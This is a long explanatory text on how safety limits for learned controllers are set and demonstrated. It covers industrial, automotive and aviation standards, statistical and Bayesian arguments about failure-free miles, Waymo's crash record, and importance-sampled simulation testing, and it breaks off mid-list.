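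Suppose a machine without protection would injure someone once in 10,000 hours, and its emergency brake fails once in every 1,000 times it is triggered. If a sensor triggers the brake for every hazard, the injury rate falls to one in 10 million hours. If the sensor misses 10% of hazards, the rate is about one in 100,000 hours, even though the brake is as reliable as before. A learned controller can fail in this way while every component is working. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

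Carmakers have their own standard, ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could control it. The combined rating determines which safety measures they must take. Salem and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't state how much risk is acceptable or how much each measure removes. That was tolerable for driver assistance, because a driver who could overrule the system served as the reference for acceptable risk, but a driverless taxi has no driver to provide that reference.

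### Europe's figure for driverless vehicles

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative whole-vehicle criterion for bringing driverless vehicles to market. The figure draws on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle is no riskier than comparable transport.

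At an average speed of 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, so the footnote allows 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. That is less than a third of the American rate of 1.10 in 2025. At 15 mph, a more typical speed in a congested city, it allows 0.67. An hourly limit permits more deaths per mile at lower speeds, so a developer needs to know the average speed to compare the limit with American statistics.

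Most of the 100-fold gap that makes the aviation figure look stricter disappears in common units. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, has a total probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If every such failure kills everyone aboard, a passenger's risk of death from system failures is also 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the driverless rules but left the footnote unchanged. It lets manufacturers sell any number of cars with automated valet parking, while every other type of driverless vehicle is still capped at 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 4,000 hours a year, the footnote would allow 0.6 deaths a year in total.

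The regulation also contains requirements that need no estimate of p. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

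Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum braking of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system may take to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. For a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the formula gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. A car that hits a vehicle that cut in two seconds ahead therefore fails the requirement, however good its average record. If the gap was one second, the regulation allows that a collision may be unavoidable.

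The new rules make no such allowance for valet parking. They cap the speed at 30 km/h and require the car to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. An absolute requirement is more realistic for a car that can stop within a few metres.

### The cost ratios these limits imply

We can work backwards from the aviation and European figures to the cost ratio that would justify each, although neither figure came from one. Under the break-even formula, C/b is about 1/p*. In this table, we assume that an airliner carries 150 passengers who each gain $100 an hour over their next-best option, and that a taxi travelling at 30 mph provides $0.50 of benefit per mile.

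| Limit | Benefit per hour | Implied C/b | Implied cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | $15,000 | 1 billion | $15 trillion |
| All 100 conditions together, 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | $15,000 | 10 million | $150 billion |
| European vehicle figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | $15 | 10 million | $150 million |

The $15 trillion in the top row is misleading because it compares the whole benefit of flying with only one of 100 possible catastrophes. The $150 billion figure is fairer, and it is still about 70 times the value of 150 lives at the current American valuation of $14.2 million each.

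With that valuation, a rate of one crash in about 142,000 flight hours would be acceptable under the formula. An airline that flew a million hours a year could lose seven aircraft annually and still break even by this calculation. In practice, its passengers would leave, and the benefit of $15,000 an hour would be lost. The calculation also uses the wrong baseline, since the alternative to a new airliner is usually an existing one that crashes far less often.

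The European figure implies a value of $150 million for a life, more than ten times the American value. The Commission started from the accident record of existing transport, so the $150 million is not its own valuation of a life.

Past accident rates are a practical basis for a regulator's limit because the data already exist and the limit requires a new system to be roughly as safe as what people accept today, without anyone having to defend a price for a death. But the limit is the same however much the system would help people. A driverless ambulance service in a region with no ambulances would have to meet the same limit as a driverless taxi in a city full of taxis.

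### Applying the limits to learned components

Aviation regulators have so far kept their safety targets and looked for new kinds of evidence. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Showing that a learned system meets those expectations is difficult. For conventional software, engineers break the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones and check that the code satisfies each. Nobody can fully describe a learned component's behaviour this way, because it depends on the training data as well as the design. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers chose the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how the system handles unfamiliar inputs.

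Aviation rules for learned controllers are still incomplete. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data but leave reinforcement learning for later, and a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper, open for comment until August, that covers reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent. The guidance that applies to a controller trained by trial and error and flying without a pilot is therefore the newest.

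The FAA similarly states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

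Developers therefore have a target of 10⁻⁹ but no settled way to prove that a neural network meets it. Relaxing the target for learned components would be hard to defend, because a failure does passengers the same harm whether the faulty part was learned or written by hand.

### Standards without a number

Road regulators mostly describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. The European regulation requires a vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, based on accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. The approval authority then assesses the manufacturer's safety case through spot checks and tests. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

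Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, compare the European text with UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. They note that both define what makes risk unreasonable without defining risk itself. Both also treat safety as relative and accept some remaining risk, whereas in everyday speech "safe" often means free of danger. An absolute standard would be impractical, because a car that avoided every conceivable risk would hardly move.

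The UN regulation compares the machine with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, a higher standard than an ordinary manually driven one. Britain has a similar standard. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that driverless vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make the country's roads safer overall.

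In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving proposed a less demanding test, a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm than human driving. Suppose human drivers overall cause 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles and careful drivers cause 0.6. A controller that causes 0.8 passes this test but is less safe than a careful driver. Keeping it off the road would result in 0.3 more deaths for every 100 million miles of average human driving it would have replaced, but approving it would put some passengers at greater risk than if they had driven themselves.

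Another test, from British workplace law, requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 mining case, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, a sensor that prevents 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles would save 0.2 lives a year, worth $2.84 million at the American valuation. At $5 million a year, the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the British test would require the company to buy the sensor at any cost below about $8.5 million a year.

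The duty applies even to a company whose cars are already safer than human drivers, because the company is judged against what it could still do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also set rough outer limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Road crashes killed about one in 9,300 US residents in 2025, so ordinary driving would slightly exceed the upper limit.

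### Waymo's approval before release

A new software version has no crash record yet, so a developer can't use one to decide whether to release it. Waymo therefore treats the release decision separately from the crash record. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), the company's account of its safety case, takes absence of unreasonable risk as the standard for release. It divides hazards into three groups: those from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), from its driving behaviour, and from running the service.

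*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for approving each new release of the driving software. They include tests of how well the software avoids collisions and a prediction of how often it will crash. After release, the company can compare the actual crash rate with the prediction and with the rate for human drivers.

Approving each release on its own evidence is the right response to faults introduced by an update, such as the school-bus fault. However, this approach relies heavily on the company's predictions and its judgement of what counts as unreasonable.

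### Whether to wait for a safer car

A strict limit keeps dangerous controllers off the road, but human drivers continue to kill people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimated how road deaths would differ if driverless cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves varied their assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the short-term cases and in every long-term one, and the difference was more than half a million lives in some cases.

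A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose driverless cars could replace a tenth of American driving. At the 2025 rate, that tenth kills about 3,660 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save about 370 of those lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save about 3,300. Under early release, the cars are 10% safer for five years and 90% safer after that.

| If developers wait for 90% safer cars | Cars ready after | Lives lost by waiting |
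|---|---|---|
| They improve just as fast without public deployment | 5 years | About 1,800 |
| They improve half as fast without it | 10 years | About 18,300 |

Waiting leads to ten times as many lost lives if the cars need public driving to improve. Critics of early release doubt that they do, since developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a human ready to take over. If those methods work equally well, the only lives lost by waiting are those that slightly safer cars would have saved in the meantime. Developers surely learn something from driving on public roads that they don't learn from simulation, but how much is an empirical question and may differ between companies.

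Another reply is that an early fatal crash could damage public trust and lead regulators to ban all driverless cars, and the ban might still be in force when much safer ones were ready. If cars improve equally fast with or without deployment, a seven-month delay would cancel all the gains from early release. If they improve half as fast without deployment, the delay would have to last more than five and a half years. But Waymo kept operating after Cruise lost its licence, so a single failure doesn't necessarily stop a whole industry.

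Early release may also save some people at the expense of others. A net saving of 370 lives a year could mean 800 fewer deaths among people in cars and 430 more among pedestrians. Under the expected-value rule, that is an improvement. Koopman and Widen, whose work Nolte and colleagues discuss, argue that a safety assessment must consider more than net harm. The European regulation partly does this by forbidding a vehicle to prioritise its occupants' lives over those of people outside. It also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable, which would rule out valuing a child's life at twice an adult's.

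These replies weaken the case for releasing cars that are barely better than human drivers, but they don't justify waiting for near-perfection. Once a car is clearly safer for pedestrians as well as passengers, the harm-shifting objection no longer applies, and each further year of delay leads to more deaths than it did when the car was only 10% safer.

Surveys suggest that the public wants a large safety margin. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that people would tolerate driverless cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Based on the American death rate, that means between 0.22 and 0.28 deaths per 100 million miles, which is somewhat stricter than the European figure at 30 mph. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do when a driverless taxi is cheap and arrives quickly, but public tolerance still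 matters because even very safe cars provide no benefit if people won't ride in them.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average. Many must be overrating themselves, but most drivers can be safer than average because a dangerous minority pushes up the average death rate. Someone who causes half as many deaths per mile as the average driver would nearly double their own rate by switching to a taxi that is only 10% safer than average.

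## How much failure-free operation proves

A limit such as one death per 100 million miles is useful only if someone can show that a controller meets it. The most direct evidence is a long period of operation without failure, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each unit of operation, independently of every other unit. Its chance of completing n units without a failure is

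(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, testers reject any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the solution to

e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n failure-free units, the upper limit on the failure probability p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Ten thousand failure-free episodes of the toy controller support a limit of only about one failure in 3,300 episodes, but the required limit is one in a million. Dividing 3 by the required limit gives the approximate number of failure-free units the test needs.

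| Limit | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| Toy controller, one failure per million episodes | 3 million episodes |
| Driving, one death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| European vehicle figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours (900 million miles at 30 mph) |
| One catastrophic condition in an airliner, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

Even a car that causes half as many deaths as the limit allows would probably fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without causing one.

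If one failure occurs, the testers have to ask how often a car at the limit would have had no more than one. The equation becomes

e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05

which gives np ≈ 4.74. To support one death per 100 million miles, the car now needs 474 million miles in total instead of 300 million. With two deaths it needs 630 million, and with three 775 million.

Developers should fix the length of the test before it starts. Suppose they plan for 300 million miles, see one death, and extend the test to 474 million. A car whose death rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

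### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied these formulas to driverless cars. It used the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. This table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
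| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so much longer because an estimate that precise needs about 96 failures, and a car as safe as a human driver takes 8.8 billion miles to cause 96 deaths. For the third row, let H be the human rate and λ the car's true rate:

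n = λ[(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a car that is safer an 80% chance of passing. The gap between the two rates is squared, so confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. A car with a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers would need 215 billion miles.

Large improvements are much easier to demonstrate. If a car causes 80% fewer deaths than the 2013 average, it has about an 87% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that it is safer than that average.

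Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. That fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo now drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half but would need 55 years to cover 11 billion.

They concluded that developers can't prove a car safe by test-driving it before release. Waymo's mileage doesn't refute this, because most of it comes from running a taxi service, so the company had to deploy the cars before it could collect the evidence.

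### The older argument about aircraft software

In 1993, aviation researchers Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability such software needs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers running in parallel about 34 years.

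Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long to give enough confidence.

Confidence grows slowly with failure-free operation. Suppose we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the Bayesian probability that the software will run another s hours without one is t/(t + s). If it has run for 1,000 hours, that probability is 50% for the next 1,000 hours and about one in a million for the next billion hours.

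Butler and Finelli argue that building the system from several separately written versions, like an aircraft's backup channels, does not remove the need for such long testing. Each version could be allowed to fail as often as once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of testing would be enough for each. But this works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would require testing them together for as long as testing for the original limit.

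Failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, so another approach is to project that trend forward with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing either. Zhao and colleagues add that the latest update can make the software worse even when the overall trend is improving, and the model's projection won't reflect that until the next failure.

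Developers of driverless cars count disengagements, the occasions when a human takes over during a supervised test. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate from their trend. Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to measure safety, because a nervous supervisor takes over unnecessarily and an inattentive one misses real danger. As the car gets better, the supervisor may also trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements can fall partly because people have stopped noticing problems.

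The 1993 arguments are weaker for cars than for aircraft. At 30 mph, one death per 100 million miles is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the aviation figure, and thousands of taxis can accumulate hours at once. The arguments still apply to the strictest industrial systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety integrity level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

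### Why 95% confidence doesn't settle the decision

A car exactly at the safety limit has only a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. That doesn't mean a car that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose 100 car designs each drive 300 million miles and pass if no one is killed. Ten of them average one death per billion miles, and the other 90 are just over the limit of one per 100 million. About 7.4 of the good designs and 4.5 of the bad ones will pass, so 38% of the designs that pass are over the limit.

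Even a genuine 95% probability wouldn't be enough for an expected-value decision. If p is uncertain, the expected value of a mile is

b − E[p](b + C)

where E[p] is the mean of p over everything the developer thinks it could be. The probability that p is below the limit doesn't appear in the formula.

Take a developer who is 99% sure that p is 10⁻⁹ per mile but gives a 1% chance to 10⁻⁴, perhaps because of an undiscovered fault. The mean is

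0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The expected failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per mile, a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸, even though the developer is 99% confident that the car meets that limit. If each mile brings a benefit of $0.50 and each failure costs $50 million, deployment loses about $49.50 a mile on average.

Fortunately, a car that bad, with p = 10⁻⁴, has less than a 1% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a failure. After about 47,000 failure-free miles, the developer's mean falls to the limit of 10⁻⁸, and after 100,000 it is close to 10⁻⁹.

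But this works only if the test includes conditions that would reveal the suspected fault. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the car can't cope with snow. Waymo says its present cities have no appreciable snowfall, so another 100 million miles there would barely reduce that doubt. For driving in snow, the mean would still be about 10⁻⁶.

### Starting from what an assessor can justify

To calculate a mean or a probability for p, an assessor needs a prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of p before the test. Few people can justify a complete prior. When a test produces no failures, details of the prior that nobody had a reason for can determine the answer.

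Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for only part of a prior. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the claim to test is that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers, so the limit p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The method has four steps:

1. The assessor sets an engineering goal, ε, and a probability θ that the car meets it. Here the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and θ is 90%. The assessor also sets a floor, the lowest rate that any car could achieve.
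2. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the assessor keeps all of them.
3. A theorem identifies the prior that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test. If the test had no deaths, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal. The other 10% goes just above the limit, where an inadequate car is most likely to get through the test unnoticed.
4. Bayes' theorem combines that prior with n clean miles to give the lowest confidence the assessor could reasonably have:

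θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

A car at the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record after 69 million miles, and one just over the limit has a 47% chance. A clean record over that distance, which is a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock require, therefore gives a confidence of 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The next table applies the formula to other starting beliefs.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Clean miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
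|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the car meets the goal needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, while one who starts at 95% needs no test. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the assessor's prior. The method also can't support a claim stronger than that goal, however far the car drives.

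Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would ask how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later proved sound. That evidence is sensible to use, but it is a lot to expect it to justify being 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human. One of the paper's co-authors made much the same concession in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, which says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

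Under the rule of three, a single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, but with the 90% prior, the same formula gives a rise from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest death rate they consider at one per 10¹⁵ miles, and after a death the worst prior moves the whole 90% down to that rate. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death nearly rules it out and leaves most of the probability on the car being inadequate.

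A floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles is too optimistic. Americans take about 300 years to drive that far, and even a perfect car will sometimes be hit by a drunk driver. Raising the floor to one death per 100 billion miles cuts the requirement to about 710 million miles. The assessor has to justify the floor before a death occurs, because a floor justified only afterwards could be used to explain the death away.

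The worst-case prior for confidence differs from the worst-case prior for the mean of p, and Zhao and colleagues warn that substituting one for the other gives optimistic results. They give a separate formula for the mean. With the 90% prior, the highest possible mean falls below the human rate after 3.6 million failure-free miles, and with the 10% prior after about 100 million. For an expected-value decision, 95% confidence can therefore be too strict as well as too weak. A 10% chance that the car is slightly worse than a human adds little expected harm, and a few million miles are enough to rule out a terrible car.

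### When the log leaves out the type of failure

A conservative method can still give an optimistic answer if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a hazard. The assessor in the paper is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions.

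Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. After one failure, if the log records only that a failure happened, a finite number of further failure-free decisions restores 95% confidence. If the log also records the type, and the assessor has a prior only for the total failure rate, no number of further failure-free decisions restores that confidence.

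This happens because the assessor's prior allows for a reliable monitor that never misses a hazard and only occasionally raises a false alarm. One missed hazard rules out that monitor, and in the worst case all the remaining monitors are unreliable. With the vaguer log, the failure might have been a false alarm, so the assessor can't rule out any monitor.

Assessors can avoid requiring infinitely many failure-free decisions if they have evidence for a minimum rate of each type of failure. Even then, a monitor that fails after about 900 billion clean decisions needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from a log that doesn't record failure types. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed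 hazards, or one of each.

Salako and Muhammad argue that such extreme priors matter even if nobody believes them, because the assessor's evidence doesn't rule them out. A claim that fails under one of these priors therefore goes beyond the evidence. This standard is reasonable for a regulator deciding what a company has proved, but it is a poor way to estimate what will probably happen.

Even with better records, analysts need judgement. When a monitor applies the brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it before they can call the intervention a success or a false alarm.

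Both papers mostly assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad also try a model in which the assessor has some doubt about this. In that model, failure-free decisions raise the worst-case confidence at first, but eventually lower it towards zero. A very long failure-free run might mean that the monitor is excellent, or that conditions have stayed easy.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

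Waymo has the largest record of driverless operation. Its latest figures as of late November 2026 run through June and cover 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate.

The count is only three, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The count's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. One extra crash would change the reduction from 95% to 93%.

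Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Under the rule of three, driving that far without a death would give an upper limit equal to the national rate, which would only just show that the cars are no worse than average. With one death the limit would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, and with two it would be 2.3.

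The drop in serious crashes is still good indirect evidence about deaths, because Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results can support a prior, but they depend on how realistically the simulator models other road users.

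The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes with an injury, against 404 expected from human drivers, and in seven with pedestrians, against 93 expected. They were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent count and its limits

The independent study that found 68% fewer crashes is *Rise of the machines* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies must report incidents to NHTSA, but many of the reports describe trivial contact. To make the comparison fair, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Of 736 incidents across all companies, 159 met or might have met that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human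 driver.

One study found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers, but the results varied by city. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though only two Waymo crashes there met the study's criteria.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that it has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and have about a one in three chance of having none.

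The study's data end in 2024 and cover less than a fifth of Waymo's present mileage. Teoh and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Teoh calls the results "encouraging signs", but he and his colleagues caution in the study that a crash rate below the human average, which includes bad drivers, doesn't by itself make a service safe.

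The choice of human benchmark has a particularly large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and that of Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which explains a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. Waymo also weights its benchmark by neighbourhood, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, and the two benchmarks cover different periods. Waymo's benchmark is better for judging how well the car drives on its actual routes, but it depends on more modelling. Even against their lower benchmark, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes, although this figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

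Empty cars also complicate injury statistics. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) estimated this effect for driverless vehicles from several companies. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised the 28% to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap.

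Jang compares the outcomes of crashes, not their frequency, so the 42% can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's results. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and its own airbags work whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the improvement. An empty car that injures nobody also benefits the public, unless the taxis' empty trips add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

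### One record for many versions of the software

The calculations so far treat Waymo's 271 million miles as if one controller drove them all, but the company changed its software many times over those miles. Waymo defends pooling the versions by arguing that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely group different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic braking. Recent versions also contribute more of the miles because the fleet now drives much further.

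Using the pooled record is fair if the question is how Waymo has affected road safety so far, but that record is much less useful for judging the version on the road today. If a bad update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for 10 million miles, they would have about two extra serious crashes. The pooled reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 91%, which would still look excellent.

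Waymo now drives enough miles to check each software version separately for serious crashes, if the version stays in use long enough. Human drivers would have about ten such crashes over the 50 million miles driven in a quarter, so a version with none or one would clearly be better. A quarter without a death gives an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national rate. An assessor may count evidence from the previous version only to the extent that they are confident the update made nothing worse.

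At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, or earlier as its fleet grows. If its cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Waymo should by then have a good chance of proving that they cause fewer. But the proof would apply to the average of all the versions of its driving system that it had run.

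## Searching for rare failures before deployment

A new software release has no road record, but developers can run it in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody and testers choose the situations. A test full of difficult situations produces failures much sooner than ordinary driving, but it also makes the controller look far more dangerous than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result according to how common the situation is in ordinary driving compared with the test.

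### Testing difficult situations more often

Suppose the toy controller, which fails once in 100,000 episodes, fails only in low sun. If low sun occurs in one episode in 1,000, the controller fails in 1% of low-sun episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes would include about ten with low sun and usually no failures.

Now suppose the testers run 5,000 of the 10,000 episodes in low sun. Low sun is then 500 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure.

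| Situation | Share of real episodes | Share of test | Weight | Expected failures in test | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.1 weighted failures by 10,000 episodes gives 0.00001, the correct failure probability. The number of failures will typically differ from 50 by about seven, so the estimate will typically be off by about 14%. The estimated return is therefore about −9, with a standard error of about 1.4, compared with a true standard error of 32 for the random test of the same size. Random testing would need about 5 million episodes to be as precise.

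In general, if situation x has probability P(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, its weight is P(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

But an unbiased estimate can still mislead, because its errors cancel out only on average and the testers see a single result. Suppose the controller also fails once in 100,000 episodes in normal light, for a reason nobody suspects, so the true p is about 0.00002. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 episodes in normal light contain no failure, in which case the estimate is half the true value. In the other 5% of cases, there is usually one failure, and its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.0002, ten times the true value.

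Setting the weights also requires knowing how common low sun is. If it really occurs in three episodes out of 1,000, the controller fails three times as often as estimated, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake.

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

The testers in this example already knew that low sun caused failures. With a learned controller, they usually have to discover the difficult situations. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2018 by training a second network to predict failures:

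1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting conditions, how far the training had progressed, how much random noise they had added to the agent's actions, and whether it failed.
2. They trained a network on these records to estimate f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x.
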